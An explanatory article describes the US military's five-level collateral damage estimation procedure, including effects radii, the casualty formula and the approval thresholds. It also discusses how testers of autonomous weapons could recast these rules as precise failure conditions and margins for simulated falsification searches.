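# The US military's collateral damage estimation procedure as a test standard for autonomous weapons

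## What is collateral damage estimation, and why might a weapon tester use it?

Collateral damage estimation (CDE) means forecasting, before a military strike, the incidental harm it will do to civilians and civilian property. The US armed forces follow a written joint procedure for it, the collateral damage estimation methodology (CDM). An analyst works through up to five levels of increasing detail. At each of the first four, the analyst draws a hazard area around the target, using a distance from a table, and checks whether it contains any civilians or civilian property. If it doesn't, the call is "low", and the procedure supports the strike under that level's restrictions. If it does, the call is "high" and the analysis continues, ending if necessary in an estimate of the number of casualties. The fullest public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral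 Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015).

Human planners use the procedure when choosing bombs, missiles and shells. It may also help people who test autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. A tester has to define failure before the test, and the US military has already expressed part of that definition in distances and numbers.

### What a search for failures needs

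Engineers often test autonomous systems by falsification, which means searching simulated runs for one in which the system breaks a stated requirement, rather than trying to prove that it always behaves. A computer does the searching, so it must be able to check the requirement. It can't check whether a weapon "hit the wrong thing" until someone specifies whose intention determines what counts as wrong and how near a miss must land to count as a hit. "Caused excessive harm" is even harder to check, because harm is excessive only in comparison with something else, and two reasonable people can watch the same run and disagree about whether the harm was excessive.

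Take a robot cart that carries linen through a hospital. "The cart must not endanger anyone" has the same defect. "The cart must never come within half a metre of a person" does not. The simulator keeps a trace of each run, which is a time-stamped record of where the cart and every person were. The half-metre rule can serve as a failure condition, a statement so precise that any trace either satisfies or violates it. It also yields a margin, a signed number for how far a run is from a violation:

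margin = (closest distance between the cart and any person during the run) − 0.5 metres

Suppose the cart's closest approach in one run is 1.3 metres, which gives a margin of +0.8. In another run a nurse steps out of a doorway two seconds later, the cart passes at 0.6 metres, and the margin drops to +0.1. Both runs pass, but the drop helps the tester choose what to try next, such as later doorway timings, a heavier load or a wetter floor. Once the cart passes someone at 0.35 metres, the margin is −0.15, and the tester has a counterexample with a full record of how it came about. With only a yes or no for each run, the search would be little better than guessing. If the search finds no counterexample, that doesn't prove the cart always meets the requirement.

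Much of the CDM already works roughly this way. An analyst compares a distance with a tabulated radius, or a casualty count with a number that commanders have set in their orders. One difficulty is that the analyst judges a strike before it happens, from what the planners know, while the tester judges a complete record of it afterwards.

### The five questions

The Joint Chiefs of Staff boil the procedure down to five questions that someone must answer before engaging any target. Slightly simplified, they are:

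1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Do any protected people, buildings or sites ("collateral objects"), or hazards such as a chemical plume, lie within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Can a different weapon, or a different way of using it, reduce the damage and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties is the attack likely to cause?
5. Are the collateral effects excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and do the rules of engagement (the orders on when and how forces may fire) send the decision to the next level of command?

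Positive identification (PID) is the determination that the object is the intended target, and without it the process stops. In the Joint Staff's November 2009 briefing, *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)*, the PID question is "Can I PID the object I want to affect?" By 2015, the question was whether PID had been established. The Joint Chiefs explained that the wording changed because identification is not primarily the CDE analyst's job. The analyst confirms that someone has identified the target and then takes it as given. In a footnote to the same question, the Joint Chiefs note that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, so the analyst's estimate does not assess the most common cause of these incidents.

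Most of the technical work goes into the question about other weapons and methods. In *Guest Post*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, the law professor Gregory McNeal observes that commentators tend to jump from identifying the target to weighing civilian harm against military gain, and miss the steps planners take first to reduce the harm. He imagines a building in which a 1,000-pound bomb would kill everyone in Rooms 1 and 2 and nobody in Room 3. Planners might switch to a 500-pound bomb, bury the bomb before it detonates, or set it off in the corner of Room 1 farthest from Room 2. Any of these might spare the people in Room 2. McNeal points out that none of them helps if the civilians have moved into Room 1.

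The last question has two parts. No table can settle whether harm is excessive. But whether the decision has to go up the chain of command depends largely on a threshold in the orders for the operation, and a computer could check that.

Certified analysts in operations centres produce the formal estimates. If a target may disappear within minutes, a ground controller, a forward observer or an aircrew can make a "field" estimate, usually by voice, which the Joint Chiefs call a degraded mode of the procedure. The methodology covers conventional munitions, but the 2015 instruction does not require it for direct-fire weapons such as tank cannon, machine guns and aircraft guns of up to 105 mm. With these weapons, the risk to bystanders comes from the spread of the rounds, not the explosion. This exemption matters to a tester because a gun turret on an autonomous vehicle would fall outside the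 written standard, while a drone that dives into its target with an explosive warhead could fall inside it.

In 2015, the military had no joint method for estimating collateral damage from cyber operations and related capabilities. The Joint Chiefs told commands that any method they developed themselves should address the same five questions, with modified considerations. That is a modest precedent for a tester to use the questions in a new setting.

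The questions are based on three rules of the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires forces to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, meaning steps that are practicable given the information reasonably available at the time. *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), published by the French forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE), states that collateral damage is therefore a violation only if it is excessive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff present the CDM as a way of meeting the duty of precaution and an aid to judging proportionality, but say that nothing in it limits or increases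 anyone's rights and obligations under the law of war. A tester therefore cannot establish whether a simulated strike is lawful just by checking it against the procedure's rules.

### Versions, and what the public can read

The documents' numbers are easy to confuse. In August 2007 the military issued a manual numbered CJCSM 3160.01B. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) cancelled it, merged its contents with a separate policy on sites that forces must not strike, and began a new series of instructions, CJCSI 3160.01, with its own version letters. The 2015 instruction is CJCSI 3160.01B, which differs from the 2007 manual's number by a single letter. Later versions can be traced mainly through citations. Footnotes in the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* cite a version C in the 2021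 edition and a version E in the 2026 edition.

| Date | Designation | Note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 August 2007 | CJCSM 3160.01B | Manual, cancelled in 2009 |
| 13 February 2009 | CJCSI 3160.01 | First instruction; public |
| 12 October 2012 | CJCSI 3160.01A | Superseded in 2015 |
| 11 December 2015 | CJCSI 3160.01B | Fullest public text |
| 9 April 2018 | CJCSI 3160.01C | Cited in the 2021 syllabus |
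| Probably 2021 or later | CJCSI 3160.01D | Inferred from the lettering |
| 31 July 2024 | CJCSI 3160.01E | Cited in the 2026 syllabus |

The Joint Chiefs did not intend either public version of the instruction for general readers. The 2015 version is still marked "not approved for public release", although a Defense Department website now hosts it, and the American Civil Liberties Union hosts the 2009 version. Outsiders do not have the wording now in force or the tables of effects radii, which are on a password-protected page of the military's Secret-level network. An outside tester can copy the form of a rule, such as "no civilian building within radius R of the aimpoint", but has to supply the value of R.

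The public text is probably more outdated in its details than in its overall structure. The 2026 course teaches the same five levels under nearly the same names. But in the 2015 revision alone, the Joint Chiefs removed an analysis of minimum target size from Level 2, changed the handling of human shields, and added a calculation for large buildings with both military and civilian uses. According to Defense Daily, the Defense Department says it routinely updates the methodology with analysis of weapons and strikes, so similar details have probably changed since then.

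### A quasi-formal procedure

Large parts of the CDM come close to being a strictly formal procedure, one that gives the same output to everyone who uses the same input. Level 1 has eight steps in a fixed order. One step ends the process if nobody has positively identified the target, and another ends it if nobody can confirm that the target is a valid military one. Analysts take radii from tables. They may not rest an estimate solely on a harm-reducing technique that the instruction does not authorise, and the Joint Chiefs want every command to apply the method consistently. In its 2009 briefing, the Joint Staff said the methodology "codifies and standardizes" the estimate.

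The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the methodology "a balance of probability, statistical analysis, and operational art", and they warn analysts and commanders against mistaking its values for "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". Operational objectives, danger to friendly forces and other considerations may outweigh the estimate in a commander's decision, and commanders should not treat it as the sole justification for delaying fire on a lawful target. In France, CICDE likewise describes the method as a support for decisions and not a restrictive framework.

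The calculation also requires judgment. When the buildings around a target differ in construction, the analyst may work from the nearest one, from the weakest one, or from each separately. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that this choice can raise or lower the casualty estimate. They ask the analyst to use the method that best reflects the situation, to be consistent, and to tell the commander what the estimate assumes. "Quasi-formal" here refers to this mixture of fixed steps and professional judgment. A tester would have to settle such choices before the search begins, because otherwise the same trace could pass under one reading of the rules and fail under another.

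The military examines whether people can apply the rules uniformly. Under the 2026 syllabus, the Joint Targeting School qualifies analysts in five days, with 18.5 hours of lectures and 12 hours of practical exercises. Students then take a one-hour written exam and a practical exam, which lasts 90 minutes for those using an electronic worksheet and 105 for those using a calculator. They need 80 percent on each. Anyone who fails either exam must repeat the course before trying again. In 2021, the school still allowed a second attempt at the written exam on the same day. All the questions come from one master file, and the other schools that teach the course may change only the lesson numbers and the welcome briefing in the shared teaching material.

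An exam with a pass mark needs an answer key, which requires problems on which trained people should agree. Such an exam is decent evidence that the procedure gives answers definite enough to grade, at least on cases that instructors have picked. A student's score doesn't show whether the estimates match the damage bombs actually do.

The course has also spread. The 2026 list of schools includes a NATO centre at RAF Molesworth in England and national schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands. The French, Australian and Dutch schools were not on the 2021 list. The European Union has its own method, described in the European External Action Service's *Avoiding and Minimizing Collateral Damage in EU-led Military Operations Concept* (2016). It adapts parts of a 2011 NATO methodology, with five levels and the same low and high calls, and requires at least two different means of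 identifying a target unless people have it under permanent observation.

Militaries that agree on the structure of the procedure don't necessarily agree on every number. In France, the Defence Staff sets the maximum probability of civilian injury or death allowed in a strike, and CICDE gives 0.1, 1 and 10 percent as example limits. A simulated strike that passes under the 10 percent limit could be up to a hundred times over the 0.1 percent limit.

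## How do the first four levels decide that a strike is low risk?

The table distance at each of the first four levels is the collateral effects radius (CER). The analyst compares it with the distance from the target to the nearest collateral object. With R for the radius and d for the distance to the object, the rule is:

low if R ≤ d, high if R > d

If a school stands at a distance d of 150 metres from the aimpoint, the strike is rated low risk when the radius R is 150 metres and high risk when it is 151 metres. The difference d − R is a margin like the hospital cart's.

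The rule stays the same from level to level, but the radius generally shrinks. At Level 1 it must cover nearly every non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory. By Level 4 it covers one warhead that explodes underground or inside the target, and one type of nearby building. These details come from the 2015 instruction, in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe balancing the risk of collateral damage against the risks to the mission and to friendly forces. A smaller radius leaves more objects outside it, but an aircrew that must use one particular bomb and fuze has fewer options if something changes over the target. Analysts therefore start with the largest radius and move to a smaller one only when they need it.

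The ground within the radius is the collateral hazard area (CHA). It is a circle when there is a single aimpoint. For a whole factory, the analyst can measure outward from the factory's outline. If an aircraft drops several unguided bombs, or a battery fires a pattern of shells, the analyst measures from the edge of the zone where they should land.

### Level 1

The Joint Chiefs call Level 1 "the most important and complex step" in the methodology. Its eight steps are:

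1. Confirm that someone has positively identified the target. If not, stop.
2. Locate the target and draw its outline on an image.
3. Confirm that it is a valid military target under the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's guidance. If not, stop.
4. Check whether the target also serves civilians, which would make it "dual-use".
5. Draw the hazard area with the Level 1 radius.
6. Search that area for collateral objects and human shields.
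7. Check whether the target, or anything near it, could release a chemical, biological or radiological plume.
8. Check whether the strike could do widespread, long-term or severe harm to public health or the environment, for instance by causing a flood or an uncontrollable fire.

Level 1 can end in a call of low, a call of high, or a stop, because steps 1 and 3 can end the process without a call. The call is low only if the remaining steps reveal no problem. Planners may then use any conventional weapon in the US inventory, except for some listed in the table.

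In step 6, the analyst must count buildings of any size and may ignore a structure only if it is clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen or a building without a roof. Pylons that carry electricity to civilians also count, but an irrigation ditch less than three metres wide does not. Analysts normally mark the objects on overhead images. If they have no image less than 90 days old, they must tell the commander about the added risk.

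The Joint Targeting School's 2026 course has one hour of lectures on Level 1 and two on Level 4. This is consistent with the Joint Chiefs' description, because much of the difficulty at Level 1 probably lies in finding out what is on the ground, which students can't learn from a lecture on the method.

If the analyst rates a strike as high risk, the next step depends on the reason. If collateral objects lie inside the hazard area, the analyst tries a smaller radius. A dual-use target, such as a power station that supplies both an army base and a town, always requires a casualty estimate at Level 5, because civilians may be inside the target itself and a smaller radius would not exclude them. The analyst still uses the smaller radii to assess the buildings around the target.

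Human shields also count, unless they are volunteers. The Joint Chiefs treat people who deliberately put themselves in the line of fire as direct participants in hostilities who have lost their protection. People whom the enemy has forced or tricked into being there remain protected. If nobody knows which group a person belongs to, the analyst must treat that person as protected.

The instruction is less clear about when shields require a Level 5 estimate. In one appendix, the Joint Chiefs require it whenever the Level 1 analysis finds protected shields at the target. Elsewhere they tell analysts to count only "unmitigated" shields, apparently meaning those the chosen weapon would still endanger. The two passages are consistent if shields at the target always require Level 5, while shields farther away require it only when no change of weapon or method can protect them.

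If the target itself poses a plume or environmental hazard, as a chemical plant might, a specialist agency has to model the consequences and the analyst must make a Level 5 estimate. The same applies if the hazard is a nearby site and planners can't keep the weapon's effects away from it. If they can, the analysis ends at whichever level gives a low-risk result, but the analyst puts a warning box on the commander's graphic in case the weapon hits the site by mistake.

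### Levels 2 and 3

Level 2 applies only to precision-guided weapons. Analysts who are considering unguided bombs or artillery go straight from Level 1 to Level 3. The Level 2 table contains two radii, one for unitary weapons, which carry a single warhead, and one for cluster weapons, which scatter many small ones. Apart from exceptions in the table, each is the worst case from Level 3, where every precision-guided warhead has its own entry:

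Level 2 radius = the largest Level 3 radius of any precision-guided weapon of that type

If the target passes with the largest radius, it would also pass with the smaller ones, so planners don't have to choose a warhead yet.

Analysts can draw the Level 2 area from the edge of the whole target (the outline method) or from each aimpoint, the exact point to be hit. The outline method is useful early in planning, before anyone has picked the aimpoints. If it gives a high call, analysts can use the aimpoint method instead. A large depot might come out high by the outline method because one corner is close to a school, then low by the aimpoint method because its only aimpoint is at the opposite end. If a target has several aimpoints, the one that needed the highest level normally sets the call for the whole target. For example, if three aimpoints come out low, one each at Levels 2, 3 and 4, the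 target is "4 Low".

At Level 3, planners commit to a particular warhead. If it is precision-guided, the table may give two radii for it. The "unmitigated" radius is for a warhead that explodes on the surface or in the air, where the main danger is usually flying fragments of the weapon. The "mitigated" radius is for the same warhead with a delay fuze, so that it can bury itself completely in the ground or enter a substantial structure (one with thick walls and few openings) before it explodes. The ground or walls absorb the fragments, and the main danger becomes the soil or rubble that the explosion throws out. A warhead that can't penetrate in either way before exploding has no mitigated radius.

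Finding the radius for an unguided weapon takes more information. For unguided bombs, the radius depends on the aircraft as well as the warhead, and Level 3 has no delay-fuze option. For artillery, it depends on the gun, shell and fuze, on whether the target lies beyond half the gun's maximum range, and on how the crew aims. One method is to fire marking or adjusting rounds while an observer corrects the crew's aim. The Joint Chiefs warn that this makes collateral damage more likely, even when the call is low, and the methodology does not account for those rounds individually.

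A high-risk result at Level 3 can lead to Level 4 or directly to Level 5. For a precision-guided weapon, the analyst goes to Level 4 if planners have chosen a delay fuze and the objects remaining in the area are buildings. If the mission requires an explosion on the surface or in the air, the analyst skips Level 4 and estimates casualties at Level 5. A few warheads that can't bury themselves are exempt from this rule because they produce negligible fragmentation.

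If any part of a market, park, cemetery or other outdoor site lies inside the Level 3 area, the case must go to Level 5. Canvas tents count as outdoor sites. If there are buildings inside the area as well, the analyst still completes Level 4 for them, to help planners limit the damage. For outdoor sites, the analyst uses the mitigated radius if the weapon has a delay fuze and the unmitigated radius if it doesn't.

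### Level 4

The outdoor rule exists because the radius at the first three levels concerns fragments or debris that could hit a person standing in the open, while the Level 4 radius concerns blast that can damage a building and injure the people inside. A small Level 4 radius therefore can't show that a strike near an outdoor market is low risk, because the people there have no walls around them.

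Level 4 rests on the assumption that civilians near the target are indoors. The Joint Chiefs justify this by arguing that nobody can predict exactly where passers-by will be, so planners can protect only what they can see, detect or otherwise know about. The analyst still has to account at Level 5 for crowds that intelligence can predict, such as rush-hour traffic, a football match or a parade.

The analyst measures the distance to each nearby building and classifies its construction. The table gives a radius for each warhead against each type of structure, because a blast that leaves one building standing may bring down a weaker one. If the analyst can't identify the type of construction, the table gives an average value for an "unknown" structure, which could be too small for an especially weak building. The Joint Chiefs ask analysts to look for a reasonable match before choosing "unknown",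 and they say that the values for precision-guided weapons include assumptions that reduce the risk from misclassification.

Level 4 excludes cluster weapons, rocket-assisted shells and extended-range shells. The Joint Chiefs allow ordinary artillery and unguided bombs at this level but strongly discourage them, and say forces should use them only when no precision-guided weapon is available.

A few objects have their own rules, such as canals that stand above the surrounding land, where a strike could release the water. The analyst first uses the Level 4 radius for an unknown structure. If the canal lies inside that radius, the analyst may halve it, and the call is still low if R/2 ≤ d. For weapons below the 500-pound class, the call stays at Level 4 low even if the canal is closer than R/2. A program that applied R ≤ d to every object would therefore misclassify some canals.

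### What a low call permits

A strike is rated low risk only if it meets certain conditions, which tighten from one level to the next. The table below lists the 2015 text's conditions for precision-guided weapons. Its last column uses the Joint Chiefs' risk descriptions.

| Low call at | What planners may use | Risk of collateral damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 | Any conventional weapon, with some exceptions | Lowest |
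| Level 2 | Any precision-guided weapon of the chosen type, with some exceptions | Very low |
| Level 3, no delay fuze | The chosen warhead, or one with a smaller radius | Very low |
| Level 3, delay fuze | The same, with a delay fuze | Low |
| Level 4 | The same, with a delay fuze and an explosion underground or inside a substantial structure | Slightly elevated |

A "low" call at Level 4 thus carries more risk than one at Level 1, and even a correct low call leaves some probability of injury or damage. For that reason, the 2015 descriptions are a better guide than the Joint Staff's 2009 briefing, where a chart has "no" beside both casualties and structural damage for Levels 1 to 4, and "yes" for Level 5.

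Analysts write the main conditions into the call. A full call might read "4 Low", followed by the weapon class, the warhead and the words "delay fuze". If an aircrew drops the same bomb on the same point but sets it to explode on contact, the call no longer covers the strike. Anyone who checks a simulated strike against the estimate needs to know the weapon's warhead and fuze, as well as where it landed.

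### Ways to reduce the harm

The methodology includes five techniques for reducing collateral damage. The most important is the delay fuze, which the Level 3 and Level 4 tables take into account. Its drawback is debris from the crater, and planners have to make sure that the buried explosion still has the intended effect on the target.

A proximity fuze sets off the warhead in the air. This reduces the blast on nearby buildings and keeps the shell from penetrating a roof, but it also spreads fragments more effectively, which increases the danger to anyone outdoors. The Joint Chiefs recommend it for artillery at Level 4 because they assume that civilians will have taken cover indoors, where a shell that misses and breaks through the roof would do more harm. The recommendation could put civilians in greater danger if they are in the street instead.

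Planners can also choose the direction of attack. In weapon tests, most of the lethal effects occurred in the half-circle ahead of the warhead. Unguided weapons tend to miss long or short rather than to one side. A weapon should therefore travel on a line parallel to nearby collateral objects and away from them. Analysts who recommend a heading should try to leave the aircrew a window of at least 30 degrees. In 2009, the Joint Staff listed delivery heading among the restrictions at Level 4. By 2015 it was an optional recommendation, except when an aircraft drops several unguided bombs together. If enemy defences make the heading impractical, command policy and the rules of engagement determine whether the crew ignores it, planners find another weapon or method, or the mission ends.

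Shielding is possible when a building, dense vegetation or, in rare cases, a hill stands between the aimpoint and a collateral object. When analysts estimate casualties at Level 5, they leave out shielded objects, either by hand or with approved software.

The last technique is to move the aimpoint. Aiming at the far end of a building may keep the hazard area from reaching the house next door, provided the strike would still achieve its purpose. The Joint Chiefs suggest considering this after a strike is rated high risk at Level 4, before starting Level 5.

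Of these techniques, changing the fuze can change R, and changing the aimpoint changes d. Shielding changes neither, but can remove an object from the casualty estimate. A heading recommendation doesn't change the circle, even though the real danger is greater on one side, so an autonomous weapon could approach from the worst direction and still satisfy the distance rule.

### A worked example

Suppose planners want to use a precision-guided bomb on a concrete command post with no civilian use, no hazardous materials and no human shields. The nearest house is 60 metres from the aimpoint, and the nearest edge of an open-air market is 140 metres away. All the radii in this example are invented.

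The house and the market both lie inside the 500-metre Level 1 radius, so the strike is rated high risk. It is still rated high risk at Level 2, where the radius for unitary weapons is 300 metres.

At Level 3 the planners choose a bomb with an unmitigated radius of 200 metres. Both objects are still inside that radius, and because the market is outdoors, the case would go to Level 5 if the bomb exploded on contact. A delay fuze reduces the radius to 120 metres, which leaves the market 20 metres outside. The house is still inside, so the call remains high. But because the only object left is a building, the analyst can go to Level 4, where the radius for that kind of house is 40 metres. The house is 20 metres outside that radius, so the final call is Level 4 low, with a delay fuze.

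| Level and fuze | Radius (invented) | House at 60 m | Market at 140 m | Market at 110 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500 m | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| 2 | 300 m | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| 3, no delay fuze | 200 m | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| 3, delay fuze | 120 m | Inside | Outside by 20 m | Inside by 10 m |
| 4, delay fuze | 40 m | Outside by 20 m | Not applicable | Not applicable |

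Now suppose the market's nearest edge is 110 metres from the aimpoint. The delay-fuze radius of 120 metres reaches it, so the case goes to Level 5. The house still passes at Level 4, so the analyst has to estimate casualties only for the market. The strike may still be called low risk if the estimate doesn't exceed the casualty threshold in the orders.

The market would send the case to Level 5 even if the strike were at three in the morning and every stall were empty, because at the first four levels the analyst mainly considers where civilian places are. The time of day and the number of people there enter the calculation at Level 5. A family walking unexpectedly past the command post wouldn't affect the decision, because the methodology does not account for unpredictable passers-by.

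The planners could also try moving the aimpoint. If they shifted it 10 metres directly away from the market, the market would be 120 metres away, which equals the radius, so it would pass. They would then have to check the house again. If it was still at least 40 metres from the new aimpoint, the call would return to Level 4 low.

### Moving targets

For a moving target, the analyst uses the same comparison, but d is the distance to the nearest collateral object when the weapon explodes. The analyst decides before then and so has to predict where the target will be.

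For moving targets, the Joint Chiefs make two assumptions about the weapon. It must keep updating its aimpoint as the target manoeuvres, and, because the tables assume a fixed target, it must be about as accurate against a moving target as against a fixed one. They also say that a moving target is not a substantial structure. Exploding inside a truck therefore doesn't qualify a bomb for the smaller mitigated radius, since the truck's thin sides won't stop the fragments.

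Suppose the officer in the command post leaves in a truck, and planners want to hit it with the same bomb. They have to use the 200-metre radius instead of the 120-metre one. They could draw a circle around the truck and redraw it every few seconds, but the Joint Chiefs also allow them to measure the radius outward from the collateral objects along the likely route. The two methods are equivalent for a single point, because the distance between the truck and the house is the same from either end. The house and market don't move, so planners need to draw circles around them only once. A strike anywhere inside those circles would get a high call at Level 3.

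The truck also has to be outside the circles when the bomb explodes, not just when someone approves the strike. If it can travel at 12 metres per second and there are 25 seconds between approval and detonation, it can cover 300 metres in that time. A truck 500 metres from the house could drive straight towards it and be 200 metres away when the bomb explodes. Planners who know that the road leads away from the house might accept a shorter distance.

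The Joint Chiefs list factors to consider in this calculation, including the weapon's flight time, the delay between clearance and launch, and the target's speed and ability to manoeuvre, but they give no formula. They ask for "an appropriate amount of conservatism" and "reasonable confidence" that the target will stay far enough away. A tester can measure the actual distance at detonation from the trace, but that doesn't show whether the original call was reasonable. If the driver turned suddenly after the bomb's release, a reasonable low-risk call could still end with an explosion inside one of the circles.

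### Field estimates

People usually make field estimates for fleeting targets such as the truck. The Joint Chiefs want them to use the same concepts and tables, and someone in the chain that approves the strike should be a certified analyst. Somebody should also document the spoken call for later review.

The main restriction is that people in the field typically may not use Level 4. It would require them to identify the construction of nearby buildings, which the Joint Chiefs describe as slow and heavily dependent on intelligence. In the command post example, a forward observer could reach only a high call at Level 3, because the house is 60 metres away and the smallest available radius is 120 metres. An analyst with time to classify the house could reach a low call for the same bomb and target. Once the truck is far enough down the road that it can't re-enter either circle before the bomb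 explodes, the observer can reach a low call for it at Level 3 without knowing anything about the walls of the house.

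## How are expected casualties calculated, and who approves the strike?

Under the 2015 instruction, the analyst at Level 5 estimates how many civilians the strike will kill or injure, then compares this casualty estimate (CE) with the casualty threshold (NCV, for "non-combatant casualty cutoff value"), a number in the orders for the operation. If the estimate is above the threshold, someone more senior, normally the Secretary of Defense or the President, has to approve the strike. The Defense Department says it dropped the threshold in 2018.

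### The formula

For each civilian place that the weapon's effects could reach, the analyst calculates:

casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The affected area is the place's length times its width times its number of floors, times the fraction inside the effects radius, which the analyst estimates to the nearest 5 percent or so. Population density is the number of people expected per 1,000 square feet. The casualty factor, either 1.0 or 0.25, is the share of those people who count as casualties. The Joint Chiefs of Staff count both the dead and the injured as casualties.

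The analyst makes separate estimates for day, night and "episodic" events such as a football match. Commands can define day and night to suit local habits. If they don't, day lasts from the start of morning nautical twilight to the end of evening nautical twilight, so it begins well before sunrise.

In the earlier example, the delay-fuze radius of 120 metres reaches 10 metres, or about 33 feet, into the open-air market near the command post. Suppose the market measures 120 feet by 50, with a short side facing the command post. About 27 percent of its 6,000 square feet lies inside the radius, which the analyst rounds to 25 percent, or 1,500 square feet. Assume 8 people per 1,000 square feet by day and none by night. People outdoors have a casualty factor of 1.0, so:

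day: (1,500 ÷ 1,000) × 8 × 1.0 = 12

night: (1,500 ÷ 1,000) × 0 × 1.0 = 0

If the threshold is 5 expected casualties, the strike is rated low, with the restriction "night attack only". The nearby house adds no casualties to the estimate because it already passed at Level 4.

The Joint Chiefs don't specify whether to round the affected fraction up or down. If the analyst rounded 27 percent up to 30, the daytime figure would be 14.4. But they do tell the analyst to round the total up to a whole number, after adding the figures for all the places, any protected human shields still at risk, and any casualties that specialist agencies predict from plumes or floods. Three houses at 0.4 each come to 1.2, which rounds up to 2. If the threshold is zero, a total of 0.1 exceeds it, because 0.1 rounds up to 1.

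### How one metre can change the call

An outdoor site has a casualty factor of 1.0 if any part of it lies inside the Level 3 radius. This probably overstates the harm near the edge, where the risk to each person is lowest.

For people indoors, the analyst divides the radius in half. If even one corner of the building lies in the inner half, the factor is 1.0 for the whole affected area. If the building lies only in the outer half, the factor is 0.25. The Joint Staff illustrated the same rule in 2009 with a strike on a bridge near a football stadium, a restaurant and a garage, two of which had a factor of 1.0 and the third 0.25.

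Suppose the mission against the command post requires a bomb that explodes on contact. The unmitigated radius of 200 metres covers the entire market, and the daytime casualty estimate for the market rises from 12 to 48. For people indoors, the analyst uses the mitigated Level 3 radius of 120 metres, even though the bomb has no delay fuze. The halfway line is therefore 60 metres from the aimpoint, right at the nearest wall of the house.

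The Joint Chiefs define the two halves in their rules on canals, where the halfway line is part of the outer half. If the same definition applies here, the house has a factor of 0.25. The example assumes the house has 2,000 square feet of floor space, all within the radius, with 2 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 4 by night. The table compares three versions of the strike, with a threshold of 5.

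| Version of the strike | Market, day / night | House, day / night | Total, day / night | Call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay fuze | 12 / 0 | Not counted | 12 / 0 | Low, night attack only |
| Explodes on contact, house at 60 m | 48 / 0 | 1 / 2 | 49 / 2 | Low, night attack only |
| Explodes on contact, house at 59 m | 48 / 0 | 4 / 8 | 52 / 8 | High |

Moving the house one metre closer barely changes the danger to the people inside, but it quadruples their part of the casualty estimate and may move the approval decision to Washington. A tester could define the margin as the threshold minus the lower of the two totals. With that one-metre move, the margin would jump from +3 to −3, so it would be of little help to a computer search in detecting that a violation was near.

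Dual-use targets have a stricter rule. Every part of the target within the unmitigated Level 3 radius has a factor of 1.0, whatever the fuze, because the analyst doesn't assume that anything shields the people inside from fragments. If the command post shared a 10,000-square-foot building with a civilian telephone exchange, and there were 3 civilians per 1,000 square feet by day, the exchange alone would add 30 casualties to the estimate. If intelligence analysts know how many civilians are in the affected part of the building, the analyst uses that number instead.

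### Where the densities come from

The 2015 instruction contains a blank population density table that lists more than two dozen kinds of place, from slum housing and schools to foundries and stadiums, with columns for day, night and events. Each regional command is responsible for its own figures and can use several tables if parts of its region differ. The Joint Chiefs base the densities on standard maximum figures for each activity, which should raise the casualty estimates.

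Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces the tables. It uses open sources to model the occupancy of 50 types of facility (Woody, Urban and colleagues, 2022, *Challenges In Modeling Residential Building Occupancy*). For homes, the researchers estimate density from census and survey data on households and dwellings. In the simplest case, if an average household of five lives in an average dwelling of 1,000 square feet, the density is 5 people per 1,000 square feet.

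This method depends on the quality of the census. Venezuela and Mali publish average household sizes but not dwelling sizes, so the laboratory had to find substitutes. North Korea reports both, but Woody and colleagues question the reliability of its figures. The laboratory generally states the uncertainty of its density estimates, but not for those from its census tool, because the tool uses census figures as if they were correct.

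The casualty worksheet has room for only one population density per period, so the total doesn't reflect any uncertainty in that figure. If the market's daytime density could be from 2 to 8, the estimate could be from 3 to 12, which means it could fall below or above the threshold of 5.

Old data can also distort the estimate. Marc Garlasco, who worked on US targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and later became military adviser to the Dutch organisation PAX, told Defense Daily that planners used historical census figures. He thought this gave their models a built-in bias.

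Analysts can replace the table's population density with a better estimate, such as one based on a ground commander's assessment or observations of people's daily routines. If drone footage showed traders sleeping at their stalls, the analyst could replace the table's night density of zero for the market. The new estimate is valid only while the target remains positively identified and the observed routine continues. If nobody knows how many people use a group of tents, the analyst uses the table's density for poor rural homes.

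### From the estimate to an approval

A Level 5 call is low if at least one of the estimates is no higher than the threshold. The analyst then restricts the attack to the periods that pass. If a festival would fill the market after dark, the restriction might be "night attack only", with the festival excluded. An event can also make a strike less dangerous. If everyone in a neighbourhood leaves for a ceremony elsewhere, the analyst can restrict the attack to the hours of the ceremony. To check such restrictions in a trace, a tester would need the time of detonation, because a weapon launched at night could circle until daylight and then strike.

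If every estimate is above the threshold, the call is "5 high". Only Level 5 can produce a final call of "high". The target then counts as "sensitive" and goes through the Sensitive Target Approval and Review procedure. The Secretary of Defense or the President must approve the strike, unless orders have delegated that power to a commander. The Joint Staff did not mention this exception in its 2009 briefing.

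A target can be sensitive even when the casualty estimate is low, for example because the weapon's effects would cross an international border, the target could release a chemical plume, or the political consequences would be serious. So a strike may need the President's approval even if the estimate is zero.

The Secretary or the President normally sets the threshold in the rules of engagement. If they don't, the regional commander can set one, and higher headquarters can add stricter limits. According to the Joint Staff, in Afghanistan in 2009 US rules applied to US aircraft and other rules to the rest, so who had to approve a strike on a given target could depend on the aircraft's nationality. The methodology does not limit a commander's right of self-defence, including when troops are under fire.

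### The threshold and the law

The casualty threshold determines who approves the strike. Comparing the estimate with the threshold doesn't establish whether the strike is lawful, because that depends on proportionality, which also takes the military advantage into account.

If the threshold is 5, a strike expected to cause 4 casualties gets a low call even when the target is a nearly useless radio mast, in which case the harm could well be excessive and the strike unlawful. A strike expected to cause 12 gets a high call, but it could be lawful if it stopped an imminent rocket attack on a city.

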